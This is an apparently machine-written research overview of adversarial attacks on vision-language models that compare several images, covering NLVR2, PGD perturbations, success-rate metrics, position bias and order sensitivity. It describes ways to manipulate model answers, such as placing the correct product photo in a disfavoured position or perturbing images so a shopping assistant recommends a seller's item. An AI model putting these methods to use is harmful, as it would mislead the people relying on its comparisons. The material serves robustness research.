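# Adversarial robustness of vision-language models on tasks that compare several images

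## What is a comparison task, and what does it mean to attack one?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text or with a label. It can often take several images at once, which allows it to do comparison tasks, where the correct answer depends on two or more images together.

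One item in NLVR2 (Natural Language for Visual Reasoning for Real), a public dataset that recurs in research on these attacks, consists of two photographs of dogs and a sentence. The model has to say whether the sentence is true of the two photographs. The sentence begins "The left image contains twice the number of dogs as the right image" and also requires at least two of the dogs to be standing. The model needs both photographs to compare the counts. If there are four dogs on the left and two on the right, the first half of the sentence is true, but a third dog on the right would make it false. An attacker can therefore cause a wrong answer by altering either photograph.

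Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) made 107,292 such items for *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*. They picked 124 kinds of animal and object that tend to appear in busy scenes, such as acorns, which usually appear with other acorns, and used an image search engine to collect sets of similar photographs. Crowdworkers removed duplicates and ranked dull pictures last, which left sets of eight, and the researchers split each set at random into four pairs. A worker then chose two of the pairs and wrote one sentence that was true of both and false of the other two. Each of the four pairs, together with the sentence, became a separate item. A worker, usually a different one, labelled each item again from scratch, and the researchers dropped the 8.5% of items where the labels disagreed.

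Because of the four pairs, the same sentence appears with both labels, so its wording alone doesn't indicate which label is correct. A program that always answers "True" gets 51.1% of the public test set right, as does a network trained on the sentences alone. A network trained on the photographs alone gets 51.9%, and people get about 96%. Guessing on a balanced true-or-false task like this one gives 50% accuracy, called the chance level, and a model that scores well above it must be using the text and photographs together.

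A model may not use both photographs for every NLVR2 sentence. One sentence is only about whether the front paws of the dog on the left touch the ground, so the other image is irrelevant. In a sample of 800 sentences, Suhr and colleagues found an explicit comparison such as "more than" in 8% and an exact number in 41%. An NLVR2 score therefore covers strict comparisons, counts across both images, and some questions about a single image.

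The label is also easy to misread. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an item as true when the text matches at least one of the two images. This is a mistake, because no single image could match the dog sentence. It probably doesn't affect the paper's attack, which uses the label but not the explanation of it.

Comparison tasks come in other formats. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026), an attack on models that take several images, gives the example of two pictures and the question of which shows "a more economically advanced place". Another of its examples is the question of how many running white compact cars appear in all the images together. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about the differences between two images and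 questions whose answer options are images. In an odd-one-out question, the model sees, say, four pictures and picks the one that does not belong, so whether a picture is the right answer depends on the others. In a best-image task, the model picks one image from a set, as when a shopping assistant picks one product photo from a page of results.

A task can include several images without requiring the model to compare them. Tian and colleagues also built a test that shows a model up to 20 images, asks how many cats are in each, and expects a list such as [3, 2, 0]. Each correct count depends on only one image, so if the other images change the model's count, that error is unrelated to comparison.

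### How several images enter a model

The BEiT3 model splits an NLVR2 item in two. As *Image as a Foreign Language* (2022) sets out, it encodes the first photograph together with the sentence, encodes the second photograph together with the same sentence, joins the two resulting vectors end to end and passes them to a classifier. *VL-BEiT* (2022) uses the same scheme. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the photographs, $t$ for the sentence and $E$ for the encoder:

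$$z = [\,E(x_1, t)\,;\,E(x_2, t)\,], \qquad \text{answer} = \text{classifier}(z)$$

$x_1$ cannot affect the encoding of $x_2$. The last few layers do all the comparing, using one summary vector per photograph. For the dog item, each vector has to contain something like a dog count, and the final layers have to compute whether one count is double the other. An attacker who alters only the left photograph changes only that photograph's half of $z$.

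Current VLMs put all the images into a single sequence. The model first turns each image into image tokens, which are vectors that the language model processes much as it processes words. The LLaVA family of open models uses 576 tokens per image, according to Tian and colleagues, so the input for a pair is the label "Image 1:", 576 image tokens, the label "Image 2:", another 576 image tokens, and the question, in that order. Similarly, the earlier *VisualBERT* (2019) gave the features of the two NLVR2 photographs different marker vectors, called segment embeddings, to tell them apart.

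What connects the images in such a sequence is attention, the operation by which each token draws information from other tokens. Token $i$ carries a query vector $q_i$, and every token $j$ carries a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The better the query fits a key, the more of that token's value flows in:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

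Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $h_i$ is the new content of token $i$. The sums run only over positions up to $i$, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This restriction is called causal attention. It suits text, which a language model generates from left to right. Photographs have no reading order, but Tian and colleagues point out that most VLMs apply the same rule to them.

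The result is lopsided. Every token of image 2 can draw on all 576 tokens of image 1, while the tokens of image 1 cannot draw on image 2 at all. A question placed at the end can draw on both. For comparison, Tian and colleagues tried two other arrangements, one in which each image attends only to itself and one in which every image attends to every other. (The order of the images can change a model's answer even where it should not, with no attacker involved.)

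This arrangement lets an attacker change the model's internal vectors for image 2 by altering only the pixels of image 1, which BEiT3's encoder does not allow. A change to image 2 cannot affect the vectors for image 1, though it still affects how the model processes the question and the answer. Ishmam and colleagues built their attack around the influence of earlier images on later ones, and one part of it trains the altered images to draw attention from the clean tokens.

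### What the attacker changes and knows

A perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, made in order to change the model's answer. The budget, or epsilon ($\epsilon$), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight. In symbols, a perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest single change.

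Budgets vary widely between papers. In their main tests, Zheng and colleagues allow 2/255 and Ishmam and colleagues allow 12/255. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) allows 16/255 on NLVR2, eight times the smallest budget. Any comparison of the three papers' success rates needs to state these budgets. Some attackers instead use a patch, a small area in which they can change the pixels without limit. Zheng and colleagues also test a patch that covers 2% of the image.

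The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget that limits the change. A white-box attack requires the target model's weights because it uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. In a transfer attack, an attacker without those weights computes the perturbation on a surrogate model they can access, then applies it to the target.

How far an attack has to transfer differs from paper to paper. In *VLATTACK* the surrogate is a public pre-trained model, and the target is a version of the same model that somebody has trained further on a particular task. The two share most or all of their structure. The attack also sends its altered inputs to the target to check whether the answer has changed, and tries something else if it has not. Ishmam and colleagues compute theirs on a model called Mantis-CLIP and apply it to others, among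 them Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-v1.6, without using the weights of those models. (They also report results on Mantis-CLIP itself, and those measure no transfer.)

An attacker computes an ordinary perturbation for one specific image and has to start again for the next. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds unchanged to many different images. Ishmam and colleagues learn theirs from 17,000 training samples. They imagine an attacker who serves advertisements or posts pictures in comments on a web page that a model will later process. This attacker does not control how many other images are on the page, what they show or what order they come in, and so could not tailor a perturbation to them.

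Attacks can also be untargeted, succeeding if the model gives any wrong answer, or targeted, succeeding only if it gives the answer the attacker chose beforehand. This distinction doesn't matter for a single true-or-false item, which has only one wrong answer. It does matter over a whole dataset, where an attacker may want the model to answer "False" every time, even when "False" is correct. When a model chooses among product photos, a targeted attack is the natural kind, because a seller wants his own photo to win and gains little if the model picks a different wrong one.

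### Computing a perturbation

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose the correct answer to an item is "True", and the model gives "True" a score $s_T$ and "False" a score $s_F$. The margin is $m = s_T - s_F$, which tells how far the model's preference is from tipping to the other answer. The usual training loss for this item is $L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. Raising the loss therefore means lowering the margin, and when $m$ falls below zero the answer flips. Despite its name, PGD used as an attack climbs the loss:

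$$x^{(i+1)} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for every pixel value. PGD uses only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the same step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original. Clipping keeps the result within the range that an image file can store.

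Here is the third step of an attack with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 3, for three pixel values on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Original value | Before the step | Sign of gradient | After the move | After projection | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 126 | + | 129 | 128 | 128 |
| 60 | 60 | − | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 252 | 255 | + | 258 | 258 | 255 |

The first value had already risen by 6 and would now be 9 levels above its original, so the projection lowers it to 128. The second had gone up once and down once, and its new value is well within budget. The third is also within budget, but it is capped at 255, the maximum for a pixel. The attack then computes a new gradient on the altered image and repeats the procedure. Zheng and colleagues run 10 such steps in their main tests. Yin and colleagues run up to 40, each of about 2.5 levels.

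Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values. Suppose, for illustration, that changing any one of them by one level shifts the margin by 0.00001. Changing every value by three levels, each in the direction that lowers the margin, would then lower it by about 10, which is enough to overturn a very confident answer. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the margin by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. This calculation treats the model as linear near the image, which is only roughly true, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

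The loss does not have to involve the answer. Yin and colleagues cannot assume they know how the target produces its answer, so on images they use PGD to push the surrogate's internal features away from their values on the clean image. Zheng and colleagues do use the answer. They push the model's final feature vector away from the classifier's weights for the correct label, and for a pair they update both photographs at once. Ishmam and colleagues combine five losses and optimise them with AdamW, which is ordinarily used to train models. Choosing what to optimise when the answer depends on several images is a separate design problem.

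### When does an attack count as a success?

Most papers on these attacks report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs that count as successes, but they differ in which inputs they count.

For each dataset, including NLVR2, Yin and colleagues draw 5,000 items that the target model answered correctly before the attack and count how many it gets wrong afterward. Ishmam and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the percentage of attacked examples that lead to incorrect outputs, without excluding those the model already got wrong. They list 6,967 NLVR2 items, exactly the size of the public test set, which suggests but does not prove that they scored every item.

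A hypothetical model answers 840 of 1,000 true-or-false items correctly, close to the 84.38% accuracy that Zheng and colleagues measured for an unattacked BEiT3 on the public NLVR2 test set. Half the items are true and half are false, and the model makes 80 errors on each half.

| What the attack does | Wrong answers afterwards | ASR, all wrong answers count | ASR, only newly wrong answers count |
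|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 16% | 0% |
| Reduces the model to guessing | about 500 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Forces "False" on every item | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| Turns half of the correct answers wrong and leaves the rest alone | 580 | 58% | 50% |
| Turns every correct answer wrong and leaves the rest alone | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a model answers 840 of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly before an attack. If all wrong answers count as successes for the attack, an attack with no effect scores 16%. This overstates the attack's success more for weaker models, and a reader who does not know the model's accuracy without the attack cannot correct for it. An attack that reduces the model to guessing scores about 50% whether all wrong answers count or only the newly wrong ones, because it spoils about 420 of the 840 correct answers and repairs about 80 of the 160 wrong ones.

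A rate of 50% on a balanced task is hard to interpret because it can come from a model that can no longer use the images at all, or from one whose answer the attacker fully controls and always sets to "False". Telling these cases apart requires the answers themselves, or at least the share of "True" and "False" among them. Guessing cannot produce rates well above 50% on a balanced task, so the attack must be steering the model towards the wrong answer item by item. This usually means that the attacker computed each perturbation using the correct answer or the model's own clean answer.

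Some papers avoid the problem by reporting accuracy after the attack, as Zheng and colleagues do for NLVR2. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the attack success rate (ASR) that counts all wrong answers. The ASR expected from random guessing depends on the number of options. In a choice among four images, a model that guesses at random is wrong 75% of the time, so an attack that only reduces the model to guessing has an ASR of 75%.

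## How reliably do models compare images when nobody attacks them?

Models get many comparison tasks wrong even without an attack. BEiT3 misses about one in six NLVR2 items on unaltered photographs, and scores on newer tests are mostly lower. Some of these errors come from harmless changes, such as swapping the order of the two images, which an attacker could make on purpose.

### Can a model do well on NLVR2 without comparing anything?

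A high score on unattacked images is evidence of comparison only if the model had no easier way to find the answer. NLVR2 is designed so that the sentence alone doesn't reveal the answer, but the photographs alone might. The workers chose which two pairs each sentence would be true of, and they may have favoured certain kinds of picture.

*NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis* (Suhr and Artzi, 2019) looked for visual bias in photograph pairs that occur more than once in the training data. Of the 33,866 pairs that occur twice, 62.8% had the same label both times, compared with the 50% expected if workers had assigned labels at random. Of the 345 pairs that occur three times, 37.1% had the same label all three times, against an expected 25%.

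They then worked out the worst case, a program that ignores the sentence and always gives the most common label for each image pair. The development set has 6,982 items. In 2,300 of them, the same pair appears once as "True" and once as "False", so the program gets half right, or 1,150. In another 3,562, the pair repeats with the same label, and in the last 1,120 the pair appears only once. The program gets every item in both of these groups right, for a total of 5,832, or 83.53%.

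That is close to BEiT3's score, but the program takes its labels from the answer key, which no real model could do. The network trained on the photographs alone did barely better than guessing. Suhr and Artzi also checked two models of the time on the public test items whose pairs appear with both labels, where the shortcut doesn't help. VisualBERT got 65.7% of these right, compared with 67.0% overall, and a similar model called LXMERT got 73.1%, compared with 74.5%, so the bias raised their scores by only a point or so. The official NLVR2 release now includes these balanced subsets, so anyone who attacks a newer model can repeat the check.

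The older NLVR dataset, from 2017, avoids the problem because a program generated its images. Each image shows boxes of simple coloured shapes, and the model has to say whether a sentence about them is true. Wu, Brantley and Artzi (2024), in *A Surprising Failure?*, tested three models on 5,940 of these items in the winter of 2023–24. People get 95.4% right, and always giving the more common label gets 56.2%. GPT-4V scored 59.9%, the open model IDEFICS 55.9% and Gemini Pro 49.9%.

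IDEFICS answered "True" on 5,826 of the 5,940 items and Gemini Pro answered "False" on 4,981, so neither was doing much comparing. An attack that forced "True" on every item would barely change IDEFICS's output, but would have a measured success rate of about 44%.

All three models are old, and models have improved a great deal since. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of nearly identical images with different correct answers. GPT-4o, released a few months after the NLVR experiment, got both images right in 23.3% of pairs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 78.6%.

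### Scores on broader tests

NLVR2 only asks whether a sentence is true. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MUIRBENCH*, cover many more kinds of task with 2,600 multiple-choice questions and 11,264 images, between two and nine per question. They sort the questions by how the images relate to one another, and use ten relations:

- moments in a time sequence
- ordered pages of a document or slide deck
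- panels that tell a story
- images that fill in each other's gaps
- a picture and a crop or enlargement of it
- several views of one scene
- several views of one object
- images that are similar overall
- images that share some elements and differ in others
- images with no clear relation

Half of the questions are unanswerable, so the correct choice is an option such as "None of the choices provided". The researchers made each one from an answerable question by changing as little as possible. They altered the answer options in 40.5% of cases, the question in 35.3% and the images in 24.2%. For example, if a question asks which photo shows the same building as the first, replacing the matching photo makes it unanswerable. A model that just picks the most similar-looking photo gets the original right but the altered version wrong.

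GPT-4o was the most accurate of the 20 models in the main test, scoring 68.0%, compared with 93.2% for people and 24.0% for guessing. Its accuracy was 26.8 points lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, which implies about 55% on the unanswerable half and 81% on the answerable half. Its accuracy also varied widely by task.

| MuirBench task | Questions | Guessing | GPT-4o | People |
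|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and text | 464 | 24% | 87% | 95% |
| Finding the same building | 292 | 21% | 80% | 86% |
| Spotting differences | 340 | 23% | 60% | 93% |
| Finding a shared attribute | 196 | 20% | 56% | 88% |
| Counting across images | 234 | 21% | 49% | 95% |
| Putting images in order | 64 | 23% | 23% | 88% |

GPT-4o was already at the level of guessing on the ordering task, so an attack could not have made it much worse. The difference-spotting and counting tasks are closest to the subject of this report, and GPT-4o got around half of those questions wrong without any attack.

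Smaller open models did worse. Mantis-8B with a CLIP image encoder, apparently the model on which Ishmam and colleagues compute their attack, got 37.4%. That leaves it about 13 points above guessing, and 13 points is not much for an attack to take away. (NLVR2 is an easier test, and models tuned for it score far higher there.)

MuirBench is still in use. *Visual Tokens on Demand* (2026), a paper on processing many images efficiently, includes it and NLVR2 among its eight tests. But the 68% comes from a 2024 model and shouldn't be taken as the state of the art. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 on VisualFLIP suggests that current models would do much better.

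Another common test is BLINK, whose questions people can answer almost at a glance. Its validation set has 1,901 multiple-choice questions in 14 subtasks, according to *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (2026). Several subtasks need more than one image. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes subtasks in which the model must pick the jigsaw piece that continues a picture, judge visual similarity or artistic style, tell real photographs from generated ones, or work out how the camera moved between two views. Others, such as judging which of two points in a photograph is closer, involve a single image. An overall BLINK score mixes comparison with single-image perception, so only the multi-image subtask scores are a useful baseline here.

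In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that controls how the relevant evidence is spread over the images, unlike the benchmarks above. A program assembled its 13,800 questions from photographs with hand-labelled objects. In one of the counting tests, the model always gets seven images with the same total number of target objects, but the objects are spread over two, three or four of the images. All three model families (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2) did worse when the objects were spread over more images, and accuracy fell almost to zero in the harder settings. The test is strict because only the exact count is correct.

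Das and colleagues found that the length of the input affects accuracy more than the number of images does. When they averaged neighbouring image tokens, shortening the sequence by a factor of four to eight, accuracy rose even though the model had less information. Blurring the images by a similar amount without shortening the sequence did not produce the same gain. LLaVA-OneVision did best when the whole set of images used about as many tokens as one or two images normally would. These are 2024 models, and longer training on several images may have reduced the problem since.

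### Does the order of the images matter?

A model's rating of how similar two images are should not depend on which image comes first. Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PAIRBENCH* by asking models to rate the similarity of two images from 1 to 10, then asking again with the images swapped.

The test uses 500 photographs from each of two public collections, along with a set of images that differ in where objects are placed. Each original is paired with a slightly smaller copy of itself, a transformed copy of itself and a transformed copy of an unrelated image. The transformations are rotation, blur, colour changes, perspective shifts and elastic distortion. The model is prompted either to ignore the transformation or to take it into account. The test has about 70,000 pairs, some of which consist of an image and a caption instead of two images.

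Feizi and colleagues count a pair as symmetric if the two scores differ by no more than one point:

$$\text{symmetry} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,b)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|s(a,b) - s(b,a)| \le 1\,\big]$$

Here $s(a,b)$ is the score when $a$ comes first and $N$ is the number of pairs. A reply without a valid score counts as a failure. InternVL2.5-8B was symmetric on 95.2% of pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash on 93.2%, GPT-4o on 91.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 88.7%. Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were symmetric on only about 75%, so for about one pair in four, swapping the images changed the score by at least two points or a reply had no valid score.

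In individual cases, swapping the order of two images can change a model's score drastically. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a photograph of a sandwich and a purple-tinted copy a 10 when the original came first, correctly ignoring the colour. When the tinted copy came first, it described the copy as a mould, possibly for dental work, and gave the pair a 1. GPT-4o's score for a similar pair fell from 8 to 3.

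The averages, however, include the image-and-caption pairs, on which several open models look perfectly symmetric only because their prompt format always puts the image first. The measure also doesn't account for how much the results of two identical requests might differ. A model can be symmetric without being accurate, since one that gave every pair a 7 would be perfectly symmetric. Phi-3.5-vision scored 90.1% for symmetry, but of the ten models in the main results, its ratings agreed least with the correct ones.

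Image encoders that produce one vector per picture score a pair of images the same in either order, because the angle between two vectors doesn't depend on their order. Feizi and colleagues found that such encoders usually matched the correct ratings better than the open VLMs did. The VLMs' sensitivity to image order probably comes from causal attention, which applies after the encoder.

Image position can have a much larger effect when the model has to choose an image. Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, gave LLaVA-OneVision-8B a caption and eight photographs and asked which one matched. A model with no position preference would pick each position about 12.5% of the time, but this model picked position 7 in 49% of cases and never picked position 4. Its accuracy was 98.9% when the matching photo was at position 7 and zero when it was at position 4.

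Xian and colleagues moved the correct image through every position in turn and found that the model's position bias changes with the location of the correct image, so no single correction, such as lowering the score of one favoured position, works in all cases. In five samples with the correct photo at position 4, the last token of the question attended most to that photo, yet the model gave position 3 the highest score. Five samples are weak evidence on their own, but the researchers also used the attention weights to adjust the output and reported accuracy gains of more than 40% over earlier correction methods. This suggests that the model often has the information it needs but fails to use it in its answer.

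Averaging accuracy over image positions can hide a position bias. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) tests whether models can pick which of two images matches a caption. A LLaVA model got about 95% right when the first image was the match and 0.8% when the second was. It chose the first image nearly every time, so its average was 48%, close to what random guessing would give. In the same study, Qwen-VL had less position bias, but its accuracy on some subtasks changed by 27 to 29 points depending on whether it explained its answer before or after giving it.

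### Does the answer change when it should?

VisualFLIP, the test on which GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-4o, has 687 pairs of images. The question is the same for both images in a pair, but a small visible edit changes the correct answer. The edit may add a tiger's face to a crowded scene, change a printed weight from 8 kg to 4 kg, move an object, or turn a mirror so that a laser beam lands elsewhere. A program created 515 pairs from templates, and an image generator made the other 172 by editing existing maths problems.

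Zhu and colleagues report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both images right. They also report a collapse rate, which is how often the model gives the same answer to both images, among pairs where it gets at least one right. For example, a pair counts as a collapse if the correct counts are 5 and 6 and the model answers 5 both times.

In the main test, the model receives the two images in separate requests, so it tests a skill that comparison depends on rather than comparison in the strict sense. A model that gives the same count for five tigers and for six could hardly tell which picture has more. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version closer to a comparison, in which the second image follows the first in the same conversation.

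| Model | Pair accuracy, separate requests | Collapse rate | Pair accuracy, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 6.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 10.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% | 52.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

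The strongest models fail on about one pair in five, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, solves only 9.2%. Several models do much worse when their first answer is still in the conversation, with Qwen3.6-Plus losing 31 points, but others are unaffected and GPT-4o improves. Zhu and colleagues asked every model to answer before explaining, which may have lowered some models' scores more than others'. They also discarded pairs that were too easy, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of such questions.

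Collapse became rarer when Zhu and colleagues made the edits bigger, which is what one would expect if the models were missing small details. As a control, they also made edits of the same size in parts of the image that have no bearing on the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer in 2% of cases, GLM-4.6V in 18%, Grok 4.3 in 25% and GPT-5-mini in 40%. Nobody had optimised these edits to mislead a model, so an attack that changed 40% of GPT-5-mini's answers on these questions would do no better than an arbitrary edit.

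### Rotation, blur and noise

In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary damage to a picture affects models' answers about relations between objects, such as where one is relative to another or what one is doing to another. They used single images, but comparing two images often depends on reading such relations correctly in both.

Turning the picture 90 degrees clockwise had the largest effects. On MMRel, a set of 1,632 yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.1 fell from 89.8% to 58.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 90.9% to 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.0% to 30.5%. On R-Bench, another yes-or-no set, GPT-5.1 lost less than two points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27.

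Part of the fall in MMRel scores may come from how answers were marked. If a cup stands to the left of a plate, rotating the picture can put the cup above the plate. Shin and colleagues still count the original answer as correct because people compensate for a tilted picture. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 30.5% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it may often have answered correctly for the picture as displayed. On a third set of questions, Reefknot, telling GPT-5.1 that a picture was rotated hardly helped. Turning the picture upright first did help, and it brought the multiple-choice scores back to within half a point of normal.

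Blur and noise lowered accuracy less. Mild blur reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy on Reefknot's multiple-choice questions from 74.1% to 62.2% for spatial position and from 95.4% to 92.0% for actions. On MMRel, four kinds of corruption lowered its accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Shin and colleagues list larger losses on R-Bench, of 9 to 12 points, but they seem to have used the wrong baseline. Those losses are consistent with subtracting from the clean score for MMRel (89.8%) rather than the one for R-Bench (80.2%). Against the R-Bench score, three of the four corruptions did not lower accuracy, and oversaturated colour lowered it by about two points.

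A drop in accuracy on single images can become a larger drop when a question requires two. If a comparison requires reading the spatial layout of both images correctly, and the errors are independent, the model reads both correctly 55% of the time when its accuracy per image is 74.1%. Blur lowers the accuracy per image to 62.2%, and the model then reads both correctly 39% of the time. The drop is 12 points on one image and 16 on the pair.

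### What could an attacker do without computing anything?

The easiest attack is to choose the order of the images. Someone who controls how a page lists eight product photos, and knows that LLaVA-OneVision-8B will choose between them, could put the best match at position 4 and be sure that it loses. This changes no pixels, so it fits within any perturbation budget, and inspecting the individual images would not reveal it. The attacker can find the favoured position by running a few examples in different orders. A seller who controls only his own photo can't do this unless he can also influence where it appears.

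He can still alter the photo in ordinary ways. Rotating a picture or blurring a small detail makes mistakes more likely, but it gives him little say over which mistake the model makes. That is enough to spoil a true-or-false answer and not much use for winning a sale. (Edits designed to make one image win are a separate matter.)

An attacker who can post to the page but cannot change the existing pictures could also add images. The counting results of Das and colleagues suggest that extra, irrelevant images would lower the accuracy of older open models just by making the input longer. Another possible attack is to remove the correct choice. GPT-4o's trouble with unanswerable MuirBench questions suggests that a model will often pick one of the remaining images when it should say that none fits.

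It is less clear how much of this applies to the best current models. Xian and colleagues' position figures come from an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the closed models in PairBench date from 2024. VisualFLIP includes models from 2026, and in its results resistance to irrelevant edits ranges from nearly complete in Qwen3.6-Plus to poor in GPT-5-mini. Researchers who test an attack can settle the question for their target model by running the same items with the images reordered, then with random noise of the same budget as the attack, and reporting how many answers change in each case.

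## What changes in the design of an attack when the answer depends on several images?

Someone who computes perturbations for a comparison has to decide which images to alter and which way to push each one. A simple model makes these choices easier to see. Suppose a VLM has to say which of two pictures shows more of something. It gives each picture a score $s$ and answers "first" when the margin

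$$D = s(x_1) - s(x_2)$$

is positive. This is an idealisation, because a real VLM doesn't normally compute one separate score per picture. The calculations below also treat the scores as linear for small changes.

To get the answer "second", the attacker has to push $D$ below zero by lowering the first score, raising the second, or both. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of $s$ at the two pictures, perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ change the margin by

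$$\Delta D \approx \delta_1 \cdot g_1 - \delta_2 \cdot g_2$$

To lower $D$ the most, the attacker shifts every pixel value in the first picture by the full budget $\epsilon$ against the sign of its gradient. This lowers $D$ by about $\epsilon \|g_1\|_1$, where $\|g_1\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the second picture, the attacker shifts every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient, which lowers $D$ by about $\epsilon \|g_2\|_1$. The budget applies to each picture separately, so altering both lowers $D$ by about $\epsilon(\|g_1\|_1 + \|g_2\|_1)$.

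Take a margin of 0.9, gradient norms of 20 and 15, and a budget of 8/255.

| Pictures altered | Largest fall in $D$ | $D$ afterwards | Answer | Budget needed to flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.63 | 0.27 | first | 11.5/255 |
| Second only | 0.47 | 0.43 | first | 15.3/255 |
| Both | 1.10 | −0.20 | second | 6.6/255 |

Perturbing two images together can fool a model even when neither perturbation works alone, so a test that alters one image at a time can overestimate the model's robustness.

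A dishonest seller might raise the score of their own product or lower a competitor's, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes an example of each. A perturbation that made a candy watch resemble an Apple Watch in a model's internal features got ChatGPT Atlas to recommend the candy watch over other products. In the opposite test, a perturbation of 4/255 made the Apple Watch resemble a candy watch, and most of the models reversed their recommendation.

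The formula still works for a VLM that reads all its images as one sequence if each gradient is the gradient of $D$ itself, which includes the influence of earlier images on later ones. But the best perturbation for one image may then depend on what the other image shows.

### Attacks on similarity metrics

Perceptual similarity metrics, which estimate how alike two pictures look to people, fit the simple model closely. Researchers often test them on which of two pictures is closer to a reference picture. The metric computes each picture's distance from the reference and selects the picture with the smaller distance, so its answer depends on the difference between two separate scores.

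Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used 12,227 such items on which all the human judges had agreed. They took whichever picture the metric considered closer and ran PGD on it until the judgement flipped, for at most 30 steps and a total change of just under 4/255. These are the results for the items where the metric initially agreed with people:

| Metric | Average gap between the two distances | Judgements flipped |
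|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 0.103 | 21% |
| L2 (plain pixel difference) | 0.036 | 24% |
| SSIM | 0.114 | 54% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.169 | 78% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.174 | 88% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 0.231 | 100% |

Within a single metric, small gaps are easier to overturn, as the formula predicts. LPIPS (AlexNet) had an average gap of only 0.024 on the items where it disagreed with people, and the attack flipped 99% of those items. The pattern does not hold across metrics, since WaDIQaM-FR has both the largest gap and the highest flip rate. Each metric has its own scale, so how easily a gap is overturned depends on its size relative to the gradient norm, and a metric whose scores change steeply can have large gaps and still be easy to flip.

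Ghildyal and Liu's loss uses both distances. If $s_a$ is the distance of the altered picture from the reference and $s_o$ that of the other picture, the attack maximises

$$J = \left(\frac{s_o}{s_o + s_a} - 1\right)^2 = \left(\frac{s_a}{s_o + s_a}\right)^2$$

Using $s_a$ alone as the objective reportedly gives similar results. This is expected because $s_o$ stays fixed and $J$ rises whenever $s_a$ rises. The gradients of $J$ and $s_a$ therefore have the same signs, and PGD uses only the signs. The other image only determines which image to attack and when to stop. So if a model scores its images separately and the attacker alters just one, attacking the comparison is the same as attacking that image's score.

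The attacks worked less well when transferred to other metrics. Ghildyal and Liu chose 2,726 items for which slightly warping the picture had already flipped the judgement of LPIPS (AlexNet). They added 20 steps of PGD and tested the altered pictures on 18 other metrics and variants, flipping between 10% and 43% of the judgements that had been correct. The attack flipped only 11% of the judgements of WaDIQaM-FR, which had failed almost every time in the white-box test.

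An attacker can also alter the reference. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, chose this option because the reference enters both similarity scores. They turned each picture into a vector with an image encoder and measured similarity by the angle between vectors. If $r$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the vectors for the reference and the two candidates, all scaled to length one, then

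$$D = r \cdot u_1 - r \cdot u_2 = r \cdot (u_1 - u_2)$$

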